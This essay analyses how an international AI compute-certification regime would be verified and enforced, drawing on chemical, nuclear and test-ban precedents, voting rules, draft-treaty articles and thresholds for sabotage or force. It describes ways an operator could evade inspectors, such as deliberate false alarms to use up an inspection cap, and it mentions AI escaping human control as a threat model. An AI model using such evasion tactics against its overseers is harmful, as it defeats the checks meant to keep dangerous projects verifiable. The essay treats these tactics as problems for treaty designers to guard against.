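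A cheat might also set off harmless alarms on purpose. If each one led to an inspection that counted towards the yearly cap of 20, an operator could use up the cap by February and start its forbidden run in March. Even without a cap, inspectors who have chased fifty false alarms at one site are likely to take less care over the next. A rival could also interfere with a sensor to get its inspectors into a sensitive building.

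Automatic triggers are therefore best used for the least intrusive steps. An alarm could start the clarification period, freeze the records and, if the reply is poor, open a focused investigation, all without any government's signature. This would get round governments' reluctance to accuse, which worries Andersson Sundén and colleagues. People should still review the particular case before anyone reads code, pauses a data centre or enters an undeclared site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be. That depends heavily on what an alarm leads to, since a high false-alarm rate is tolerable if each alarm results only in an email.

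### Adding up small breaches

An operator could keep every breach too small to justify more than a letter. Suppose five data centres belonging to the same company each show an unexplained gap of 2% in the same month, and the typical error at each is also 2%. A compliant centre would show a gap that large about one month in six, so none of the five would merit a focused investigation on its own. The five gaps together are more suspicious, because if the errors are independent, five compliant centres would show a combined gap that large only about once in 80 months.

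That is a good reason to judge small discrepancies together, but the calculation fails if the five gaps share a cause, such as an overestimate of a popular program's efficiency. Inspectors can test for this by checking centres in other countries that use the same program. If those centres show the same 2% gap, the inspectors' assumption is probably wrong.

Governments could also abuse the practice by choosing which discrepancies to add together. A country with 100 data centres, each tested monthly with a 5% false-alarm rate, will have about five false alarms a month even if it never cheats. A hostile government could present the most suspicious ones as a pattern. Iraq's long list of open questions also looked like a pattern, although many of them came from the same burnt records.

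The parties should therefore agree in advance on which discrepancies inspectors will add up, for example those at all of one operator's sites over the previous six months, including months when its accounts showed less computing than it had declared. If the combined gap is larger than error can plausibly explain, inspectors would open a focused investigation of the whole group, as they would for a single large gap. Discrepancies that the operator has explained would be removed from the total, so that they don't count against it in the next dispute.

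## Who decides that certification is lost

In the worked example, the inquiry into the missing 58 hours ended without an answer, but someone still has to decide whether the project stays certified. Different judges could reach different decisions from the same file, and some voting rules would let the accused government block any decision.

### Facts, breaches and responses

The decision requires three judgements: what the evidence shows, whether that breaches the agreement, and how to respond. Engineers are the best people to judge the evidence. They can say that the 20 suspicious hours may have been a simulation, as the staff claim, but that if the whole centre was training, it performed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the draft treaty's limit. Whether the operator broke the agreement by losing its records depends on the agreement's wording, which a lawyer could interpret without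 knowing much about chips. The response depends on how much risk governments will accept and what they would give up to reduce it, and neither engineers nor lawyers have special authority on that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates fact-finding from judgment in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors report the facts they found and how well the state cooperated. The accuser and the accused can each add their own assessment. The Executive Council of 41 member states then considers whether non-compliance has occurred and whether to act. The IAEA's secretariat similarly decided in 2003 that its reports need not use the term "non-compliance". Findlay approves because this leaves the IAEA's Board responsible for the verdict. But it also makes it easier for the Board to delay the verdict, as it did with Iran.

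The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats two of the judgements as one. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A company that trained an oversized translation model without permission would therefore be presumed to be trying to build one. The presumption means inspectors don't have to prove intent, which they seldom can. But governments would cite intent to justify their harshest responses, so the operator should at least have a chance to rebut the presumption, which the draft doesn't provide.

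Even undisputed facts may not settle how governments should respond, as Brundage (2025) argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI, and thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. In his view, the IAEA largely had comparable access and a similar reputation in June 2025, and yet "bombs are still falling". An inspectorate can't tell governments what to do about a state that won't follow the rules. It also can't help with a danger that the rules omit because negotiators could agree only on a bare minimum.

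Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to track and the thousandth much harder. It may also be hard to tell whether a company has disabled a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Governments may have little time to argue about such questions. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, whereas a dangerous step in AI could conceivably take hours or seconds, though he grants that it might take months.

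He goes too far in saying that no one really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, since Iran disputed them. He also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. That deal linked inspectors' findings to agreed limits and penalties, so his example may illustrate the lack of a working agreement on what should follow from inspectors' reports more than the weakness of inspectors.

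### The possible judges

A technical inspectorate has the strongest claim to credibility. Its staff have visited the site, don't take instructions from governments, and could rule within hours. The accused state can't outvote them, but it can refuse them access or try to have their director removed. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, at American insistence. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Governments also accept technical rulings more readily when the question is narrow. Iraq crushed its missiles after outside experts had assessed their range, but Syria and Russia have rejected the OPCW's reports on who used chemical weapons in Syria.

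A political board like the IAEA's has more authority to impose penalties, because it represents the governments that would have to bear the consequences. No member has a veto, and a simple majority was enough for both findings against Iran. The Board's speed depends on how willing its members are to act. It took 22 months to act on the main technical report for the first finding and 12 days for the second. About a third of the members abstained each time. Few small countries seem likely to vote that the United States or China had cheated.

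UN Security Council decisions can bind every UN member, including states that never joined the AI agreement. The Council can also act quickly, as when it imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so either could block a decision that it had lost its certification. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement, not from votes on sanctions or force.

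An independent court would hear both sides and publish its reasons, and its judges could not trade a verdict for a tariff cut. But international courts need a state's consent, so the accused state could still block the case. These courts are also slow. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 over American support for its rebels, and the International Court of Justice ruled in June 1986. By then the United States had stopped taking part, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. An AI agreement could do better by obtaining consent in advance and giving a small panel ten days to answer one question, such as whether an operator had a good reason to refuse access. The panel would need clearance to see secret evidence, and governments would fight over who sat on it.

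Finally, each state can decide for itself. The accused can't block this, the state can decide as quickly as it wants, and its intelligence services need not expose their sources. But other governments have no reason to accept the result. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma and before OPCW investigators had reached the town. One target was a research centre where OPCW inspectors had found nothing forbidden the previous November. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. They had some reason to distrust international procedures, because Russian vetoes had shut down the main investigation in Syria five months earlier. But Russia could not have vetoed a challenge inspection,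 which doesn't go through the Security Council.

States also judge for themselves when an agreement is vague. Resolution 1441 did not specify who would decide whether Iraq had failed to comply, and the United States and Britain made that decision themselves.

### Votes to start an inspection and votes to stop one

Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a state that suspects a secret explosion can ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 members must vote in favour for the inspection to go ahead. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining.

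The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Abstaining helps the accuser, since the inspection proceeds if 11 members don't vote. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

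To see how much the rule matters, suppose 40 governments consider a request to inspect a data centre. Fifteen are in favour, 12 are against, and 13 want to abstain to avoid offending anyone.

| Rule | What it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the test ban treaty's proportion of members | 24 votes in favour | No inspection |
| Simple majority of votes cast, as on the IAEA's Board | More votes for than against | Inspection |
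| Inspection unless three-quarters of members object, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 votes against to stop it | Inspection |
| Consensus, as in the draft AI treaty | No objections | No inspection |

Each government holds the same position in every row. Under the chemical rule, the inspection would go ahead even if only five governments wanted it and 25 opposed it.

The default under the test ban treaty changes during an inspection. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, they stop unless two-thirds of the members disagree. But drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a new majority in favour. An AI agreement could likewise let an investigation continue by default but require a new vote before anyone reads an operator's code.

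It makes sense for an inspection to need fewer votes than a verdict, because a mistaken inspection harms an innocent state much less than a mistaken verdict. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. The Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance such as non-compliance. Article IX bars the requesting and inspected states only from the vote on stopping the inspection, and gives both a right to take part in the later review. To discourage abuse, the Council can consider making a government that misuses the procedure pay some of the costs.

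Neither set of rules has really been tested. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, and no government had requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection by the time of the 2018 strikes, even though it would have needed very few votes.

### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had to deal with a Security Council in which Russia or China might protect Iran. They wrote a procedure, now known as snapback, that made a veto useless for that purpose:

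1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the old sanctions lifted.
3. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If no such resolution has passed by the end of the 30 days, the sanctions return.

Iran needed the Security Council to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. The United States, Britain or France could each restore the sanctions alone by vetoing it, and a Russian veto would only help the sanctions return. In September 2025 no veto was needed, because only four of the Council's fifteen members voted for the resolution.

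Snapback stopped permanent members from using their veto to shield an ally from renewed sanctions, but it did so by giving the accusing state most of the power to decide the case. A participant could start the countdown to renewed sanctions without any finding by the IAEA, and a permanent member could then veto any resolution to stop it. It also mattered who counted as a participant. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it no longer had the right. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but nearly all other states continued to treat them as lifted.

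The procedure also covered only the return of the sanctions. Their return revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never managed to in the year the panel existed, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

When Russia and China vetoed an extension of the Iran sanctions panel's mandate in September 2026, Russia disputed even the agenda. It said that the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Security Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

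The World Trade Organization has had the same problem. Since 1995, its dispute rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But members appoint the appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear cases, so a government that lost could stall a ruling by appealing. Drafters of a veto-proof clause for AI should therefore check every later step that needs a positive decision. The parties could, for example, appoint the inspectors and panel members, and name their replacements, when they sign the agreement.

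### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. This makes sense because these two countries run most of the projects that matter, and a ruling that either of them rejected would have little effect. Two governments can also decide faster than 35, so Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small, though they would let other states join later.

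If one of the two governments accuses the other, the accused can block a challenge inspection, because Article X requires a consensus of the Council. The rule for finding a violation is less clear. Article XI lists what the Council may do if it "determines there was a violation", including calling for sanctions, but doesn't set out how it should vote. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. A finding that can lead to sanctions sounds proactive, in which case the accused can block it. If it isn't proactive, the draft has no voting rule for it.

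A clearer definition would not help much, because the Council's two members can only agree or tie. The usual remedy, excluding the accused from the vote, would leave the accuser to decide alone. The Council would need outsiders to judge disputes between its founders. It could choose them as in commercial arbitration, with each side naming two people from an agreed list and those four choosing a fifth. This would be slower, and both governments would dislike it, but the outcome would not be known in advance.

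When either country can veto a decision, disagreement leaves the default in place, and the draft's defaults differ. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so it doesn't start if either refuses. But if one country suspects the other of a hidden run, disagreement means no inspection and probably no finding. The draft is therefore stricter with declared runs than with hidden ones.

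Article VII requires operators to power off chips that the technical body below the Council can't adequately verify, even if no violation has been proved. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could probably cancel an order to switch off its own chips. The Council also appoints the technical body's Director-General and can recall them.

The main proposed answer to these problems is for the United States and China each to run a separate verification effort. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both countries, and each would combine this with its own intelligence. This is an improvement because a veto could not hide the meter readings from a declared data centre, and neither country would need the other's permission to draw conclusions. Each would also know that the other was looking at the same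 data, which would make bluffing harder.

Separate verification still doesn't give anyone access to an undeclared building. When the evidence is ambiguous, the two efforts will probably reach different conclusions, since a government that distrusts its rival will interpret the same alarm differently. The draft doesn't guarantee other parties the unfiltered data either, so Japan or India might have to choose which of the two to believe. In effect, each state decides for itself again, with better information than before. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may act against it, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. If the party that acted sits on the Council, the consensus rule probably lets it block a finding that it was wrong. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

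### Great powers and their friends

A 2022 comparison of past violations of the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties suggests that those treaties shared the draft's weakness. It sorted the responses by three models of enforcement. A managerial response tries to resolve non-compliance through discussion, a transformational one relies on membership to change what a government wants over time, and a punitive one penalizes the violator. Small breaches led to consultation whatever the treaty prescribed, while large ones triggered the steps written in the text. The permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were largely immune to punishment, whatever the scale of the breach.

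The nuclear cases show why it is hard to separate these two influences. In 1991 the IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Iraq had a large secret programme, had just lost a war and had no powerful ally. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The alliance surely helped South Korea avoid one, but so did the tiny quantities and its cooperation with inspectors.

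The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The other treaty members let them continue, with extra reporting, and imposed no penalty. That was probably sensible, because both were destroying the weapons, and Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The biological cases are more worrying. The Soviet Union ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, which led to talks with Washington and London but no punishment. When Cuba accused the United States in 1997 of spraying crop pests from an aircraft, the treaty's members met but could not reach a firm conclusion. The accusation was probably false, but the treaty had no inspectors who could have cleared the United States.

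Calling the allies "immune" is a little too strong. In 2017 Russia's vetoes ended the investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted to let the organisation itself identify the attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild and came years late, but it shows that governments can sometimes move a decision to a body where no ally can veto it. The comparison also rests on a handful of cases, which can't show how often each kind of state escapes.

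The pattern is still discouraging for AI. An agreement would mainly need to restrain two countries, both permanent members of the UN Security Council, so nearly all of its most important cases would be the kind in which punishment has failed.

### Should certification lapse automatically?

If no political body can take certification away from the United States or China, the certificate could expire on its own. Suppose it lasts 30 days and is renewed only when inspectors confirm that they have completed the agreed checks. If the operator refuses access or can't produce its records, the certificate expires. No government has to make an accusation, and there is no vote for the operator's government to block. Expiry also keeps the certificate accurate, since it is meant to assure other states that inspectors can verify the project.

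Findlay warns that the nuclear system's process for finding non-compliance "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic". The record supports him, since none of the IAEA's cases followed the simple path laid out in the Statute. He also doubts that careful definitions would settle the ambiguous cases. But findings of non-compliance involve blame, and whether inspectors received the logs for a given week is an easier question that a rule could usually settle.

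Whether renewal depends on inspectors or on a council affects how often violators keep their certificates and compliant projects lose theirs. Suppose that ten certificates a year are disputed, that one of the ten projects is in violation, and that a council deadlocks on half of all disputes. If certificates remain valid until the council withdraws them, the violator will keep its certificate through deadlock about every other year. If they lapse unless the council renews them, an average of 4.5 compliant projects a year will lose their certificates through deadlock. Renewal by inspectors avoids deadlock, but compliant projects can still lose their certificates when a fault spoils the checks. With 200 data centres and a 2% chance of such a fault at each one every month, 48 certificates a year would lapse this way. A two-week grace period for repairs would cut that to about five if nine in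 ten repairs succeed.

Certification should lapse when inspectors could not carry out a check. An alarm alone should lead only to an inquiry, because too many alarms are false.

A rival could also try to make a certificate lapse by damaging a sensor, withdrawing its inspectors on some pretext or refusing to approve new ones. The operator should keep its certificate in these cases if it accepts a substitute check, such as a visit by inspectors from a third country. Somebody has to decide who caused the failure, so the rule can't be fully automatic. The small panel with the ten-day limit is suited to this decision because the question is narrow and mostly technical.

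A lapse in certification should have modest consequences. An agreement could list projects as certified, unverified or in violation, and only people, voting on evidence, could move a project into the last group. Unverified projects would get more meters and more visits. The IAEA already faces a similar situation. For 2024 it could not draw its broadest conclusion about 61 states, and nobody treated them all as violators. Rivals might react more strongly to an unverified American or Chinese data centre, particularly if they already wanted a pretext to act.

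There also has to be a way to regain certification. The operator with the storage fault can never produce its missing 58 hours of records, so a rule that required them would leave it unverified permanently. The Council could restore the certificate early by consensus, but a hostile member would block that. A better rule would restore the certificate after, say, three months of complete checks under closer monitoring, even though nobody will ever know what the chips were doing in those 58 hours.

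## When lost certification would justify sabotage or force

The operator that lost 58 hours of records would go on the unverified list and get more meters and more visits. A rival government might find that far too weak. If the chips spent those hours on a forbidden training run, new meters can't undo it, and the next run might be the dangerous one. The case for sabotage or force before an inquiry ends rests on four premises:

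1. A hidden AI project could give one state decisive power over its rivals, or escape human control.
2. It could do so before inspectors finish their inquiry.
3. An attack would stop it.
4. Waiting for proof would cost more, on average, than hitting an innocent project.

These have to be true of the particular project under suspicion. It isn't enough that advanced AI might be decisive in general.

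### Could a hidden project be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and missile defences that could stop whatever survived a first strike. A state with both would have much less to fear from nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think speed matters more than any single weapon, because a state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons before its rivals had countered the last ones. They expect this speed to come from an "intelligence recursion" (fully autonomous AI research), which could turn a small lead into one that rivals never close.

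Others doubt that the gap would be so wide. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. They think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could harden its nuclear forces against a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, which recursive self-improvement makes less likely. This weakens the fear of domination, but an AI that its developer could not control would give rivals a separate reason to intervene.

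A rival also has to guess what the leading state would do with its power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can give a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten their survival. If a rival gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight, and its expected loss is an eighth of its loss under full domination. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the third probability with credible commitments to restraint, though they admit that a promise made today may mean little once a government is overwhelmingly powerful.

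The size of the suspected violation matters too. A training run just over the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be a serious breach, but it probably wouldn't give anyone command of the world when companies had already trained larger models. A government considering an attack needs evidence that the hidden run took place and an estimate of what it could have produced.

### Would inspectors be too slow?

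*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that a breakthrough could arrive before a rival sees it clearly. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting "minutes, hours, or days", and Washington's surprise when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but it weakens the case for attacking early. If a recursion takes six months, inspectors can finish the 30-day inquiry in the worked example and the government can still act afterwards. If it takes three days, the government will probably be too late even if it skips the inquiry, because it still has to detect the project, agree on a response and carry it out. Attacking early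 makes sense only when there is time for an attack but not for an inquiry first. A project two weeks from completion might fit, but a government would need unusually good intelligence to know it was that close.

### Would an attack stop it?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend a large above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and depend on fragile supply chains for their chips.

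But the suspected project may be somewhere else. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training to another one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between capable states. They also expect better algorithms and hardware to reduce the need for large data centres, so an attack would delay progress without ending it.

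When a project loses certification over something it may have done last month, the target is even harder to reach, because any danger lies in a finished model that somebody may already have copied. Bombing the chips would temporarily leave the owner without a place to run the model, but it would also destroy records, as the strikes on Iran did.

### How sure must a government be?

Suppose a government puts the probability of a violation at p. C is the cost of hitting an innocent project, including the damage to every other state's faith in certification. L is the loss it avoids by stopping a guilty one. Acting is better than doing nothing if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

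p > C/(C + L)

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example, a data centre that failed two independent tests had a 12% chance of being in violation, so a government using this rule would attack it, and would hit an innocent project in 88% of such cases.

The 10% threshold applies only if attacks always work. If they work with probability q, the government can expect to avoid only q × L, and the threshold becomes C/(C + qL). With a one-in-three chance of success, the threshold rises to 25%.

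Retaliation raises the threshold further. The target can hit back whether it is guilty or innocent, so the expected harm from retaliation, R, is added in both cases and the threshold becomes (C + R)/(C + qL). If R is as large as C, a government needs to be 50% sure of the target's guilt. If R is three times C, even certainty isn't enough, because the expected harm from retaliation is as large as the harm the attack is expected to prevent.

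*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the nuclear version of this calculation. A state gains V if a first strike succeeds, with probability π, and loses D if it fails. It also loses I by making the attempt, whatever the outcome. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10 and D is 100, V must exceed about 22 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, 120 at 50%, and 1,000 at 10%. The United States and China both have nuclear forces that could survive an attack on a data centre, so an attacker must expect that the target can retaliate.

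The alternative to attacking now is often to wait and attack later, which the formula has so far left out. Suppose an inquiry would reveal the truth, but there is a chance h that a guilty project gets beyond reach in the meantime. After waiting, the government attacks only if the project is guilty, so waiting is worth p × (1 − h) × (qL − R). Attacking at once is better only if:

p > (C + R)/(C + hqL + (1 − h)R)

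The table applies this to a case where L is nine times C.

| Assumption added at each step | Probability of a violation needed to attack now |
|---|---|
| The attack always works, and the only alternative is to do nothing | 10% |
| The attack works one time in three | 25% |
| Retaliation costs as much as hitting an innocent project | 50% |
| An inquiry would settle the matter, with a 50% chance that a guilty project escapes meanwhile | 67% |
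| The same inquiry, with a 10% chance of escape | 91% |

Real inquiries don't always reveal the truth, so the right threshold in the last two rows lies somewhere between 50% and the figure shown. Even so, these modest added assumptions change a rule that permits attacks on weak suspicion into one that usually requires a violation to be more likely than not.

For someone who believes that a hidden project could cause human extinction, L is far more than nine times C. If it is a thousand times C, and attacks work a third of the time without retaliation, the threshold falls to 0.3%. A single alarm, with its 0.7% chance of being true, would then justify an attack, and the earlier example had about 120 false alarms a year. That many attacks between nuclear powers could themselves cause a catastrophe, so anyone who includes extinction in L must also include nuclear war in C and R. The threshold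 then depends on the ratio of two enormous quantities that nobody can estimate well. Because it is too uncertain to be a good basis for an attack, responses that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong are preferable.

### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange possible responses in an escalation ladder. It starts with spying on the rival's project, then moves to covert sabotage that degrades its work, and then to cyberattacks that the target is bound to notice. Above these are physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, which the paper calls probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities or threats against things unrelated to AI. Governments would explain the ladder to each other in advance so that none mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

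Their example omits sanctions and diplomatic protest. Under a certification regime these would be the obvious first responses, since they are public and easy to reverse, and a government can tie them to a particular finding. Covert sabotage has none of these advantages. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival can learn from early escalations themselves that it has crossed a line, but it won't learn this if it thinks its equipment has merely broken down.

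Covert sabotage would also corrupt the evidence that certification depends on. A saboteur who slightly slowed an honest operator's chips could create the same unexplained 8% gap as a hidden training run. Inspectors would then investigate the victim, and the saboteur's own government might cite the gap as a reason to go further. An agreement should therefore ban sabotage of certified projects outright and treat proven sabotage as a violation by the state responsible.

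A shared off-switch would do much less harm than sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches briefly, and Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chips. A temporary shutdown would be better for resolving doubts. At the rental price used earlier, switching off 50,000 chips for a week costs about $17 million and injures no one. If a mistaken shutdown does a hundredth as much harm as a mistaken strike and a shutdown works equally well, the 10% threshold falls to about 0.1%. But a switch works only on chips that have it, and a government might be tempted to use it in a trade dispute.

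### The critics, and what certification would change

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage could deter states the way nuclear weapons do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They also doubt that the threats are credible, because the attacker would face retaliation. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and it may yet make its threats more specific. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that it commit to particular responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure.

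Arnold's article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. It focuses on both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme and conclude that it was racing ahead, or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government thinks the other is about to attack and decides to attack first.

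The RAND critics, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argued that a state gains nothing by giving in, because halting its own project would leave it about as badly off as having someone destroy it. Mazarr now proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to keep their projects vulnerable, because they think a heavily protected project would frighten rivals into acting sooner.

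In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right that governments would worry about each other's projects anyway. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines, and point out that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. In their view, a state that hardens its project and rejects transparency gives "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Iraq is a counterexample, since it kept inspectors out for nearly four years but had no stockpile to hide when they returned.

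Certification would answer the RAND critics best, because a state that accepts limits could keep running its permitted AI services in safety. Giving in would then do it much less harm than an attack. Certification would also replace a vague line with a numerical limit and a dated certificate, which would reduce the problem of small steps that Wildeford and Delaney raise. The mistaken analysts Arnold describes could ask inspectors what the stockpiled chips were doing.

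Certification would do much less about undeclared sites or algorithms that need few chips. It also wouldn't make retaliation less likely, and an uncertified project might be just as hard to destroy. It could create a new danger, because both governments would know that the day a certificate lapses is an obvious moment for an attack.

How much a lost certificate matters depends on how likely an attack is. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. It found preventive attacks relatively more likely as a way to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power starting a war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival, though they think a visible recursion could change that. If the RAND finding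 is right, the state most tempted to attack may be the leader, and its rival's lapsed certificate would give it a pretext.

### Article XII of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues explicitly provide for force in Article XII of their draft treaty because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when the incentives are clear. Doing so also lets them limit the use of force. A party may take "Protective Actions" where there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The target may be a state that never joined or one that has left. These actions range from cyber operations to the seizure of chips and military strikes.

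The article sets several conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort.
- Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first.
- The acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime.
- It must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that explains its purpose and targets, says what would end the action and promises to stop when that happens.
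- The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can respond to an unjustified one as it would to any other violation.

The other parties, in return, promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it.

These are sensible limits, and the public statement is an especially good idea because the target would then know what it has to do. But the limits depend mostly on the phrase "credible evidence", which the draft doesn't define. In the worked example, a hostile government could call the 20 hours of suspicious power readings credible evidence and rely on Article II to presume that the aim was superintelligence, even though the inspectors could not rule out an innocent simulation. A clearer text would require at least two independent kinds of evidence that a forbidden run took place, and would state that missing records or a lapsed certificate are not enough.

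The exception for time-sensitive situations is also very broad, since a government can call almost any suspicion about AI urgent. The draft could instead require the government to show its evidence to a small standing panel that would answer within, say, 48 hours. A government that thought it had less time could still act, but would have to explain to the panel afterwards why it could not wait.

### Self-defence and the raid on Osirak

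Article XII appeals to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait until it is attacked. Many accept force against an attack that is about to happen, and often cite an American letter of 1841 requiring a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A high-level panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council.

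On the usual reading of the UN Charter today, a strike on a suspected data centre would be illegal without the Security Council's approval, because a training run is not an armed attack and a fear that it might produce a superweapon next year is not a fear of an imminent attack. A new treaty couldn't remove this obstacle, because under Article 103, members' duties under the Charter override their other agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, which is possible. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, such as the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 strikes on Iran, show that states attack dangerous projects, but not that the law allows it.

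The lower steps are easier to defend. Governments can usually impose their own trade restrictions without breaking general international law. A state injured by a treaty violation may also suspend some of its obligations towards the violator, provided it doesn't use force and the measure is proportionate. Parties to the treaty can also consent in advance to particular steps on their own territory, such as letting inspectors switch off chips, but a state outside the treaty won't have given that consent.

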